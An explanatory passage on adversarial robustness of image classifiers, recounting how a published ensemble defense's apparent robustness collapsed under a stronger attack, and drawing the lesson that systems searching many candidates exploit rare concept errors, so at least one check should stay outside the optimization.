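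Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their classifier correctly labeled about 72% of pictures altered to fool it on a test with ten categories, and about 48% on a test with a hundred. They also hypothesized that any classifier would be hard to fool if the changes that fool it make sense to people, as the changes that fooled theirs often did. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* cites the work as evidence that networks learn human-like visual categories if their design makes them treat different scales consistently.

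The robustness was much weaker than it had seemed. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained classifiers with the published code and searched more thoroughly for harmful changes of the same permitted size. Accuracy on altered pictures fell from 62% to 11% on the ten-category test and from 48% to 14% on the other. The design had made harmful changes harder for standard tests to find but had not eliminated them. In an earlier version of this evaluation, Fort found a bug that allowed changes ten times too large. The figures above are corrected and come from only 100 test pictures, but chance can't explain drops this large.

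Zhang and colleagues confirmed that some of the changes still looked meaningful to people, but concluded that looking meaningful is not a reliable sign of robustness. Similarly, a task-giver might inspect a chemistry system's concept of a solid, find that its clearest examples and borderline cases all look sensible, and still be wrong about what the system will accept as a solid after a long search.

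Even a rare error matters when a system searches many candidates. Suppose its concept of a superconductor wrongly includes one ordinary material in a thousand, and only ten of a million candidates superconduct. If the system finds all ten, it will also accept about 1,000 others, so roughly 99% of its discoveries will be false. Picking the highest-scoring candidates could make this worse, because their scores may come from the system's errors, as they did for some molecule generators.

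Combining a definition, a measurement and a set of examples should help, since they tend to fail for different reasons. If three tests each passed one bad candidate in a thousand and their errors were independent, only one bad candidate in a billion would pass all three. In practice the errors will overlap, and a system that optimizes for all three will tend to find bad candidates that pass them all. Developers should therefore keep at least one test out of the optimization, such as a laboratory measurement of the finished sample.
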